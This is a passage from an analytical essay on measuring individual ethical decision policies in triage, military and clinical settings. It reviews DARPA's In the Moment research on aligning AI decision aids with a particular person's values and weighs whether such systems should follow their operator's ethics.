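Teaching is a longer intervention, but its effect is harder to isolate. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who had taken a university course on technology ethics with 315 who hadn't. The students imagined developing products such as facial recognition software and rated on scales from 1 to 7 how they would decide.

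| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the scenario as a moral matter | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Would rely on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |

Foster-Hanson and colleagues had planned to survey students before and after the course, but only 33 students taking it completed both surveys, so the comparison uses only end-of-term answers. Students who choose an ethics course may already think this way, and the researchers do not conclude that the course caused the difference. They had also expected the difference in moral awareness to depend on whether a scenario spelled out the ethical concerns, but found no significant evidence that it did.

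The last two rows of the table show stated weights, like the ones that failed to predict the judgments of Page's psychology students. To find out whether the course changed anyone's decision policy, the researchers would have to vary the benefits to society and to the company across many product decisions, and fit a rule to each student's choices before and after the course.

### Military officers

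The research on officers comes closer to that. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a *conjoint survey*, which is related to the choice experiment and varies all the features of a case at random. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's precision and autonomy, the civilians killed and the soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings.

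| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths at the highest level instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |

Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had adopted it made a detectable difference, although some officers said they felt less confident if China had adopted it.

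These are real weights on case features, but they describe how trust changes between situations for the officers as a group. Nine ratings are too few to estimate nine separate weights for each officer. The officers' comments suggest that their individual rules would differ in ways that an average weight, such as −0.09 for full autonomy, does not describe. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many soldiers, which is a trade-off. Another would never fully trust AI, however good it became, which is closer to a fixed limit. A third wanted precision above 95% for strikes without a human to hold accountable, a threshold that applies only in some situations.

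Lushenko also showed the officers one scenario both before and after the nine others, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time. This agreement suggests that they were paying attention. But the whole survey took them at most ten minutes, so the agreement doesn't show that they would answer the same way a month later.

The survey also asked about trust, which Lushenko defines as expecting a technology to perform reliably. An officer could therefore trust a weapon and still consider it wrong to use. The large effect of civilian deaths suggests that the officers weren't thinking only about reliability, but we can't tell how much of the −0.31 is moral disapproval and how much is doubt about a machine that kills the wrong people.

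### Clinicians and medical students

Doctors who use AI have to decide when to follow its advice. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of their views. The first compared 93 medical students with 65 clinicians in Germany. The two groups had almost identical expectations of how AI would change medical work, with averages of 3.96 and 3.97 out of 5. But the students felt more threatened by AI as future professionals, for example in their confidence in their own skills. This difference concerns attitudes to AI, not judgments of what to do.

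In the second survey, 68 other clinicians each read one of three vignettes, assigned by day of birth. In an intensive-care case, the AI recommended a treatment that departed from the guidelines. In an emergency triage case, the AI's advice conflicted with the clinicians' judgment when time was short. In a cancer case, doctor, patient and AI were deciding together. Respondents rated statements about whether the AI's advice was explainable and trustworthy, and about who was responsible.

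Only the ratings of explainability differed significantly, with an average of 3.92 for triage and about 4.5 for the other two cases. The lack of significant differences in trust and responsibility is weak evidence that none exist, because the study could reliably detect only large effects. Its scales were also rough, since the three questions about responsibility barely correlated with each other.

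Each clinician saw only one vignette, so the study compares situations and can't show whether one clinician demands more explanation than another. The answers did vary a great deal. When clinicians in the cancer case rated whether explainability should come before trust, the standard deviation was 1.42 points, about what we would get if the answers were spread evenly over all five options. Some of these 23 clinicians may firmly refuse advice they can't understand while others don't mind it, or many may have been unsure and might have answered differently on another day. If each clinician had judged all three cases twice, Moldt and colleagues could have begun to separate these explanations.

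### People who label training data

Labellers influence AI systems less visibly, since models learn from their decisions about which posts are hateful or which answers are harmful. The crowdworkers whom Jakesch and colleagues surveyed had probably done such work, and their priorities were close to the public's, except that they picked accountability less often. The article's text describes them as less likely than the public to put performance before fairness, but its regression, which adjusts for their backgrounds, indicates that they were more likely to.

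Even a clear answer would describe crowdworkers as a group, and their average priorities don't show how any one of them labels. Measuring lasting differences between labellers requires a dataset in which the same people label the same items. Suppose two labellers review the same 400 posts, and one flags 30% while the other flags 20%. The margin of error for the gap is at most about 6 points, so the first labeller was stricter that week. If they had labelled different posts, the gap could have arisen because one of them got nastier posts. A company would need the repeated sessions and varied features of the content-filter test to find out whether the stricter labeller is always strict, and about what.

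### From a group average to one operator

Knowing that someone is an AI practitioner only slightly helps predict how highly they rate accountability. Jakesch and colleagues found one of their largest differences between practitioners and the public on this value. On a scale from 0 to 1, practitioners rated it 0.10 lower than members of the public with similar backgrounds. But ratings varied more widely among people of the same occupation and background who rated the same system, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen practitioner will rate accountability lower than a comparable member of the public about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

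Knowing more about a person's background only slightly improves predictions of their ethical judgments. The regressions for the seven values included the type of AI system and the participant's group, gender, ethnicity, age, education, politics and several kinds of experience. Together, these explained 7% to 15% of the variance in the ratings, which reduces the typical error in predicting one person's rating by only 4% to 8%. For the choices between conflicting values, the same variables explained 3% to 8% of the variance.

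Each participant rated each value only once, so the remaining 85% or more reflects momentary moods, careless answers and different interpretations of the question as well as personal values.

A group average is still a reasonable first guess about someone who hasn't judged any cases. Suppose the true weights for blame have a standard deviation of 1.5 within each of two occupations, and the occupations' averages differ by 0.6, which is proportionally about as large as the gap on accountability. If Brandt has judged no cases, switching Brandt's occupation changes the estimate of Brandt's weight by the full 0.6. If Brandt has judged 32 cases with as much scatter as Ames's ratings, a multilevel model bases two-thirds of the estimate on Brandt's own answers, and the same switch changes it by only 0.2.

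## Can an AI system be made to decide as a particular person would?

Once a hospital has enough of Brandt's answers, it must store what it learned from them in a form software can use to decide about patients Brandt has never seen. Researchers have proposed several forms, but each loses some of that information.

| Form | What it might hold for Ames | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
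| Weights | Urgency 3, benefit 1 | Exchange rates between case features | Features nobody listed, and often thresholds and vetoes |
| Attribute scores | Saving the most lives 0.7, favouring one's own unit 0.2 | Tendencies that may carry over to other kinds of decision | How Ames trades one case feature against another |
| Probability distribution | Saves the most lives in 60% of hard cases | How much Ames varies | Which cases led to which answers |
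| Past cases | 200 patients and what Ames decided | Exceptions and unusual combinations | Guidance for patients unlike any in the store |
| Written instructions | "See the sickest first, unless treatment is hopeless" | Exceptions in Ames's own words | Exact exchange rates |
| Dispositions | Tends to bend a rule when nobody is harmed | Tendencies that depend on context and can be revised | Simplicity, since someone must describe every situation formally |

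These forms overlap more than the table shows. Somebody has to choose weights even for a store of past cases, because the software finds the most similar patient and repeats Ames's decision. Suppose the new patient is a man of 82 with a failing heart, and the store contains a man of 80 with failing kidneys and a man of 60 with a failing heart. Which one is more similar depends on how much age matters compared with diagnosis. Written instructions need weights too. "Be fair" doesn't distinguish Ames from Brandt, and an instruction precise enough to do so would have to state how much benefit makes up for how much urgency.

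Dispositions are the least familiar form. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) propose them for digital assistants that make everyday choices the law leaves open, such as whether to turn down the heating to save energy. People first answer a questionnaire about what they would do in 13 scenarios, such as whether they would stop to help a post-office clerk when the queueing machine breaks down, or pick ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate. They also rate four justifications from 1 to 5. The software then infers general tendencies from the answers and corrects them using feedback. This suits a person whose behaviour changes with the situation, but 13 answers can support only a few tendencies. The proposal is also a formal model rather than a trial.

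### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme has tested the whole process, from measuring people's values to asking whether they trust a system set to match them. DARPA planned two years of work on triage by small units and another 18 months on mass-casualty events. It divided the work into measuring decision-makers, scoring how closely an algorithm matches a person, running the evaluations, and addressing legal and ethical questions. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* states the hypothesis that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that can be aligned with them.

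The programme describes people by *decision-maker attributes*, which are tendencies of the person rather than properties of the case. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on two. "Volume of life" is the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible, even at the expense of the most badly injured. "Quality of life" is the priority given to patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

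To measure an attribute, the team used *probes*, short decisions designed to bring out that attribute. Participants followed a combat medic through a series of events and chose what the medic should do at each probe. In one probe, they saw two casualties and picked one of five courses of action. Each choice received a score on the attribute, high if it favoured the patients most likely to survive and low if it favoured the most critical one.

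### From answers to an alignment score

Averaging a person's scores into a single number would treat someone who always takes a middle course the same as someone who swings between extremes. When Cohn and colleagues used single numbers as targets in an early internal test, alignment scores also bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions they had written to match the target perfectly.

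They therefore turned each person's scores into a curve with a *kernel density estimate*. This places a small bump over each score and adds the bumps together, so the curve is high where the person's scores cluster and low where they are rare:

height at x = (1/n) × Σ bump(x − score),

where n is the number of scores. The researcher chooses the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow, the curve is a row of spikes, and if they are too wide, everybody's curve looks alike.

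The team then compared the person's curve with an AI system's curve, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For distributions P and Q, it first takes their average, M, and then measures how far each is from M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 is a perfect match. This invented example uses three bands instead of curves.

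| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | JSD with Ames | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| System A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| System B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

System B has the opposite tendency to Ames and still gets 0.71, so nobody should read these scores as percentages of agreement.

A more serious weakness is that the divergence does not depend on which answer goes with which case. Suppose Ames saves the most lives in five probes out of ten and treats the worst injured in the other five. A system that made the opposite choice in every probe would still have the same distribution as Ames, and therefore an alignment score of 1.

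Smoothing also can't make up for missing answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used fewer and relied on the curves to estimate the missing answers. If Ames would save the most lives in 70% of such cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 40 probes and 26 points with 12.

### Steering a system towards a target

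The programme's partner team built two kinds of AI system. One used language models steered by written instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to treat current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute. The model's instructions defined the attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves.

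Hu and colleagues also tried asking the model repeatedly. For a high target, they collected five answers under the "high" description and five under the "low" one, then scored each option by subtracting its "low" votes from its "high" votes. An option with four "high" votes and one "low" vote would score 3, and an option with one "high" vote and four "low" votes would score −3.

| Model | No steering | Description of the attribute | Description and repeated answers |
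|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 50% | 48% | 48% |

These figures average the accuracy for high and low targets. The first column is always 50% because an unsteered model gives the same answer whichever target it is graded against. The description raised accuracy for three of the models and had no effect on Falcon's.

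*ALIGN* repeated the test with newer models, which reached 66% to 75% from a description alone. Two versions of Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, reached 81% and 83%, although both scored only 50% on fairness. Some of these differences are based on very few cases, since only three scenarios tested protocol.

High accuracy here means the model understood an instruction. The scenario writers intended the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the definition, and no real person supplied the targets. People also have several attributes at once, usually at moderate levels.

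*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula instead of the language model to make the final choice. The model is given five similar examples with their scores, then scores each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute. The formula picks the option closest to the person's target. Suppose the target is 0.9 for care and 0.2 for respect for authority. An option scored 0.7 for care and 0.6 for respect for authority is √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45 away, and one scored 0.5 and 0.1 is √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41 away, so the formula picks the second.

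If the target for care is 0.7, an option that scores 1.0 is further from it than one that scores 0.8, whereas with a weight on care, more care is always better. The formula also gives distance from the target equal weight for every attribute, so it can't represent someone for whom care matters three times as much as authority. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weighting to future work.

They tested the method on chatbot replies rather than triage. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked the reply closest to the target 59% of the time for six moral values and 68% of the time for five qualities such as helpfulness and length. Guessing would be right about half the time. Written instructions reached 55% and 57%, and did no better than guessing when the target included all five qualities. How well a model follows instructions about one attribute is therefore a poor guide to how well it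 can follow a whole profile.

*Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, describes the programme's other kind of system, which retrieves past cases. The system indexes earlier triage decisions by both the patient's condition and the profile of the person who decided, then adapts the closest match to the new patient. It also simulates how patients may get better or worse. Cohn and colleagues checked that each version's decisions reflected the intended level of an attribute before using it in their experiments.

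The general name for this ability is *steerability*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a steerable model as one whose answers faithfully reflect a chosen attribute, and points out that someone has to decide which attributes are acceptable. A system that can favour patients from the medic's own unit can presumably be set to favour other groups too.

### Does resemblance produce trust?

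Cohn and colleagues first had to show that they could use the attributes to distinguish people. Ten participants, some with medical training and some without, made decisions in three triage scenarios, and their answers seemed to cluster. Ten people are too few to establish types, but the result justified a proper test.

In that test, 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics answered about 12 probes per attribute. They then saw sets of triage decisions and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume or quality of life. The team concluded that it had used too few probes, that the AI systems needed broader training, and that participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities.

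For the next evaluation, the team cut each scenario to six probes, showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected, and used a new method for estimating distributions from few answers. It also added a standard injury score that summarised each patient's chances, so everyone now worked from the same facts, as in the Denver bullet study. Alignment now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but not for quality of life. Because the team made all these changes at once, nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

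The team then rescored the same data. Experts had originally decided what each choice revealed about an attribute, but the new method estimated this from a separate group's answers. Suppose 80% of people who strongly favour saving the most lives choose a certain option, compared with 30% of those who don't. Choosing that option multiplies the odds that a participant belongs to the first group by 80/30, or about 2.7. Three such choices multiply the odds by about 19. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

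The new method is an improvement in principle, because it accounts for which choice a person made on each probe. But Cohn and colleagues developed it after seeing that quality of life had performed badly, and tested it on the same data. Researchers who try several reasonable scoring methods on one dataset have more than a 5% chance of finding a "significant" result even if no effect exists. Scoring a new group of medics by the new method alone would show whether the result holds.

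### Sixty-four military medical staff

The programme did run another study, but with different attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides, report results for 64 military medical staff. Most of those recruited were combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The study measured how much each person

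- favours patients who are not to blame for the situation (merit),
- favours patients from their own unit (affiliation),
- protects their own safety, and
- searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions from three AI systems: one set close to their own profile, one set far from it, and one left unsteered. Alignment correlated with trust at r = 0.22 when the systems were steered on a single attribute and at r = 0.23 when steered on several. Both correlations were statistically significant.

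The correlation of 0.22 means that alignment explained about 5% of the variance in trust. If we picked two of the ratings at random, the one for the better-aligned system would be higher only about 57% of the time. The study deliberately included systems as close to and as far from each participant as possible, so the correlation would probably be lower among systems that differed less. But some people give high ratings to every system, which weakens the correlation even if alignment matters to them.

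A forced choice avoids that problem. When forced to choose, participants preferred the aligned system to the unsteered one 85% of the time. A one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

The 85% doesn't show that participants wanted a system matched to themselves in particular. They may have found the unsteered system's decisions strange, and might have preferred a system set to almost any medic's profile. A better test would compare a system set to the participant's profile with one set to a colleague's. The odds ratio is stronger evidence, since it shows that the preference grew with the degree of alignment.

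The earlier study may have missed a correlation this weak. With one rating per person, a study of 32 people would detect a true correlation of 0.22 less than a quarter of the time. Several ratings per person improve the chances, but the failure to find an effect is not strong evidence that alignment doesn't matter.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the probes predict behaviour in a more realistic setting, a virtual-reality emergency where participants could move freely and decide whom to treat. The attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties for priority, how close they stayed to them and how they reacted to a threat. The slides list these effects without their sizes, so a score might predict a medic's behaviour closely or only slightly better than chance. This is still a harder test than more multiple-choice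 questions would be, although participants knew that nobody would die.

### Are the attributes stable traits?

Cohn and colleagues treat an attribute as a trait that stays the same while behaviour varies, and call this *invariance*. A medic who wants to save the most lives may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical ones once enough others are safe. On this account, the medic's value hasn't changed.

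That may be right about this medic, but if any change in behaviour can count as the same trait in a new context, no result could contradict the claim. To make it testable, the researchers would have to say in advance which changes the trait predicts. The distributions don't help, because a wide curve could come from a medic who responds sensibly to different situations or from one who is inconsistent.

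None of the trust studies reports retesting the same people months later, and Cohn and colleagues list changes in profiles over time as a subject for future research. Their results also show that a profile depends on how it is scored, since the same answers about quality of life predicted trust under one scoring method but not another.

The list of attributes has also changed from study to study. The early work measured willingness to deny care and priority for the mission, an internal test used maximisation, orthodoxy and sacred values, and the study of 64 staff used four others. In 2025 DARPA stated that there was no canonical set, and it was still seeking attributes that generalise. This continued search suggests that the programme had not found a small set of invariant traits. The changes don't prove that any one attribute is unstable, because researchers may drop a stable trait that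 fails to predict trust.

The virtual-reality check is the best evidence for invariance, because the scores carried over from written questions to free movement, but both settings concerned triage. DARPA has added cyber defence as a second domain, which would allow researchers to run a stronger test by checking whether a score from one kind of decision predicts the same person's choices in another.

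### Can a language model skip the questions?

This measuring would be unnecessary if a language model could already predict people's moral judgments. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of these scenarios, changing a few words or even a single letter so that the meaning changed substantially. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

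| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | +3.8 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur, one of the four models, did no better than the model it was built from, despite its training on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

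The first set of correlations was less impressive than it looked because people rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad. Going by the published averages, a program that could only label each act good or bad would have reached a correlation of 0.99. The reworded scenarios were more ambiguous and people disagreed about them more, so they came closer to testing judgment.

The four models are old and mostly small, and current ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving. But reading more accurately cannot enable a model to determine whether it is answering for Ames or for Brandt.

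In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney, using the same choices people had made in earlier studies. Those people had no specified medical training, according to a Penn State news article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). Across 14 such choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models picked the less popular patient in only 0.2% to 6% of their answers. A model that always gave the majority's answer would still mispredict about 17% of individual decisions, and its answers wouldn't show which people had chosen differently.

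The models also prioritized features differently from people, especially when the features conflicted. Most people favored a younger patient over a lighter drinker, but not when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These are lexicographic rules, and some changed with context. For example, GPT-4o put drinking first when it answered all the questions in one conversation, but age first when each question came in a new one.

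People who had the option of flipping a coin often took it, while the models rarely did. Training four models on 3,960 human decisions made them flip the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice instead. The training did improve their accuracy in predicting ordinary choices, in the best case from 58% to 77%. However, the training examples described only the patients, not the person deciding, so the models learned what people in general would choose.

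Dickerson and colleagues separately tested whether language models could imitate individuals. They had 40 choices from each of 132 people. For each person, they gave the language models 20 choices as examples and asked them to answer the other 20 as that person would. They also fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 examples.

| Method | Correct predictions of the person's other choices |
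|---|---|
| Language models, no examples | 54–64% |
| Language models, 20 examples | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | 82% |

The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the person fairly well, but the language models made little use of it. It is less clear how much it helps to train a separate model for each person. A small neural network trained on everybody's choices together predicted 77% correctly, five points less than the personal networks, but personal decision trees did no better than the shared one. The comparison is rough because the personal and shared versions predicted different numbers of choices per person.

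An earlier experiment with a doctor had a similar result. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, three models were given 100 of one physician's triage choices and then made 200 new ones. Agreement with the physician, corrected for chance, rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, and those in the kidney study from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may learn more from examples. Anyone who wants to use a language model as a stand-in for a person can run the same comparison against a small model fitted to that person's choices.

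Until a language model wins that comparison, it seems better suited to the factual part of the job, which is scoring each patient's urgency and expected benefit from the notes. Ames's fitted rule would then rank the patients.

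## Should an AI system follow its operator's ethical policy?

Suppose the hospital's triage assistant ranks the queue by Ames's rule when Ames is on duty and by Brandt's rule when Brandt is. The 82-year-old man goes first on Monday, when Ames is on duty, but if the same patients had come in on Tuesday, under Brandt, the 30-year-old woman would have gone first. Even if each ranking reproduces the doctor's values perfectly, that doesn't settle whether the hospital should run its queue this way.

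### Arguments for following the operator

If the man dies waiting, Ames, the doctor on duty, has to explain why, and can't do that sincerely if the ranking came from priorities that Ames rejects. *The Human in Command* (Yildiz, 2021), a master's thesis on the users of BAIT, calls people morally autonomous if they have both the responsibility and the authority for moral supervision of the situation and the software. If the assistant has somebody else's values, Ames keeps the responsibility but loses some of the authority.

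However, people are often accountable for decisions that they aren't allowed to base on their own values. Judges have to apply laws they would have voted against. Similarly, Ames could tell the family that the department has a common rule, which Ames applied correctly.

A second argument is that experts can reasonably disagree. Cohn and colleagues point out that developers usually align decision aids with a correct answer or an expert consensus, and that triage may offer neither. If so, replacing Ames's rule with Brandt's would not correct a mistake. But if both rules are defensible, a hospital that picks one for everybody makes no mistake either. Reasonable disagreement shows that Ames's rule is permissible, but not that Ames has a right to use it.

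The practical argument for following the operator's policy is that it makes the assistant's errors easier to spot. Suppose the assistant misreads the notes badly enough to change the order of patients in 5 queues out of 100. If it uses Brandt's weights, it also departs from Ames's order in another 20 because their values differ. Ames then has 25 surprising rankings to investigate, and 20 of them contain no error. With Ames's own weights, a surprising ranking is much more likely to be a misreading. The drawback is that an assistant using Ames's weights will never give Ames a reason to question them.

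### Arguments against

Patients don't choose who is on duty, and two people with the same illness have a good claim to the same treatment. Medicine already falls short of this. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A defender of personal rules could say that the software only preserves this variation, but patients now have some protection from one doctor's views because they can change doctors or get a second opinion, and care teams discuss difficult cases. Chandak and colleagues note that language models that advise patients lack these safeguards. Software using Ames's rule could also rank far more patients than Ames will see.

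Personal rules can contain prejudice too. A weight against heavy drinkers, for instance, may reflect contempt rather than medical risk. One of the attributes in the study of 64 military medical staff was favouring patients from one's own unit, so a system matched to some of those staff would favour such patients by design. Recording a rule can help, since a prejudice is easier to challenge when it is written down as a weight. But it appears that way only if the researcher varied the right feature. Otherwise it may affect the weight on another feature, such as "likely to follow the treatment".

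Trust doesn't show that a rule is right, either. DARPA's programme found some evidence that people trust a system more when it decides as they would, and Cohn and colleagues describe trust as partly a reaction to perceived compatibility with one's own values. On that account, a prejudiced medic will tend to trust an assistant that shares the prejudice. Ames has some reason to be more confident when a colleague independently reaches the same judgment, but not when the assistant agrees, because its developers fitted it to Ames's answers.

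For some decisions, the patient has a better claim than any doctor to set the ethical policy an AI system follows. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that patients' values should shape treatment decisions from the start, not only in reaction to options that software has already ranked. Telling patients that the software has built-in values may not be enough to ensure this. The argument is strongest for choices such as life support, where one patient's values are at stake. It can't be used to decide the order of patients in a queue, since each may want to go first.

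### The peers' average or the doctor's own rule

Unlike a personal assistant, BAIT shows each doctor what colleagues would do. Suppose the department has ten doctors who work the same number of shifts. Three decide like Ames, who chooses the man 65% of the time, and seven like Brandt, who chooses him 23% of the time. On average, they would choose him 36% of the time.

| Software | Advice when Ames is on duty | Advice when Brandt is on duty |
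|---|---|---|
| Peers' policy | Woman first (64% of colleagues) | Woman first (64% of colleagues) |
| Personal policy | Man first | Woman first |

With personal software, the man goes first on 30% of shifts, and his chances depend on the rota. The peer display reduces this variation by always giving the same advice. But if every doctor follows the majority, the minority has no influence and the man never goes first, although without software he would have gone first about a third of the time.

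That is an improvement if the minority was tired or badly informed. If the doctors disagree about values, the hospital needs a reason why seven should outvote three, which an open vote on a common rule could provide. A choice experiment is a poor substitute for a vote, because the doctors taking part answered for themselves and may not have expected their answers to bind anybody.

### From "is" to "ought"

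The statement "Ames gives urgency three times the weight of benefit" describes Ames. It implies that the queue should do the same only if we add a premise such as "the queue should follow the values of the doctor responsible for it". The arguments above are about whether to accept that premise.

Health economists face the same gap when they survey the public about which treatments deserve funding. A survey may predict what people would choose, but a popular choice can be unjust, for instance if it discriminates against disabled people. The philosopher John Rawls argued that the strength of a desire is no reason to satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction is no evidence that it is true. Averaging responses can also produce priorities that no respondent holds.

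The answers also depend on the method. *A Systematic Review of Elicitation Methods for Distributional Preferences in Healthcare* found that minor changes, such as describing a gain as extra years or as better quality of life, substantially altered people's preferences. *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?* examined the assumption in earlier studies that everybody rates states of health alike. When it used each person's own ratings instead, the preference for treating the worst off was weaker than previously believed. Some of what looks like Ames's concern for urgent patients may be a belief about how bad their condition is.

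One response is to treat people's answers as judgments about a fair rule instead of as desires to satisfy. Patients, staff, funders and experts would first discuss which features should count and how much, then use a wider survey to check whether the public could accept the result. The survey results wouldn't override the group's decision, but the group would have to justify any large difference between the two. In a hospital, Ames would be asked "Which rule should all of us follow, including when you are the patient?" instead of "Which patient would you see first?"

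### Three ways to improve on the fitted rule

The least ambitious proposal is to apply Ames's rule without the noise, so that moods and lapses of attention no longer affect patients. But consistency can make the effects of a bad rule worse. Suppose Ames gives a small weight to whether patients are partly to blame for their illness, and so chooses the blameless one of two otherwise identical patients 60% of the time. Software that always picks the higher score will choose the blameless patient every time, so the other patient's chance of going first falls from 40% to zero.

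A supporter could reply that the 40% was luck and not mercy, and that the software can choose at random when two scores are close. This answers the worry about small weights but leaves open whether blame should count at all.

A second proposal is to show Ames the fitted rule and use only what Ames then endorses. The economist John Harsanyi similarly suggested that public policy should count the preferences people would have if they were well informed, had thought carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Seeing the rule can be instructive. Yildiz interviewed staff at the consulting firm Deloitte, which had built a BAIT model for decisions about public tenders. The staff valued having to put numbers on their criteria, some of which they had never consciously considered.

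Ames might see the weight for blame and set it to zero out of embarrassment, but go on penalising the same patients in practice. The researcher can test for this by showing Ames the pairs on which the old and new rules disagree. A harder case is somebody who studies a prejudiced rule and sincerely approves of it. Endorsing a rule makes it Ames's own, which matters if Ames has to answer for it. But endorsement was never meant to prove the rule right, and the patient ranked second needs a reason that doesn't depend on who Ames is.

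The third proposal supplies such reasons by keeping personal rules within professional standards. The profession would ban some features, such as race or parenthood, and set a permitted range for the other weights. Choosing the range is difficult. Under the points rule, the man of 82 goes first only if urgency counts more than twice as much as benefit. If the standards allow any ratio of urgency to benefit from 1 to 4, Ames and Brandt can both keep their rules, and the man's place still depends on the rota. If they allow only 1 to 2, the man cannot go first whoever is on duty, so Ames's policy has no effect on this pair.

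Supporters can accept this and say that the standards exist to rule out indefensible rankings, so that every patient gets one the profession can justify. That seems adequate when doctor and patient know each other and can talk. In a shared queue, the man can still object that the hospital could have treated everyone alike by choosing one defensible rule. A single rule would mainly burden doctors like Ames, and the hospital could reduce that burden by letting them override the ranking and record why.

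### Should passengers set their car's ethics?

Writers on driverless cars have debated personal ethical settings for longer. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a dial that lets passengers choose how much their own lives count compared with other people's. A setting of 0.6 gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's a weight of 0.4. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from driving on, so the car swerves.

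Contissa and colleagues defend the dial partly on legal grounds. A driver who saves their own life at a stranger's expense may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance, in no danger, may not. The dial gives the choice to the person whose life is at risk. It also allows extreme selfishness. At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, because it gives the pedestrian's death a weight of 0.05 and the passenger's risk a weight of 0.095. They doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to set a limit, much like the professional bounds on Ames's rule.

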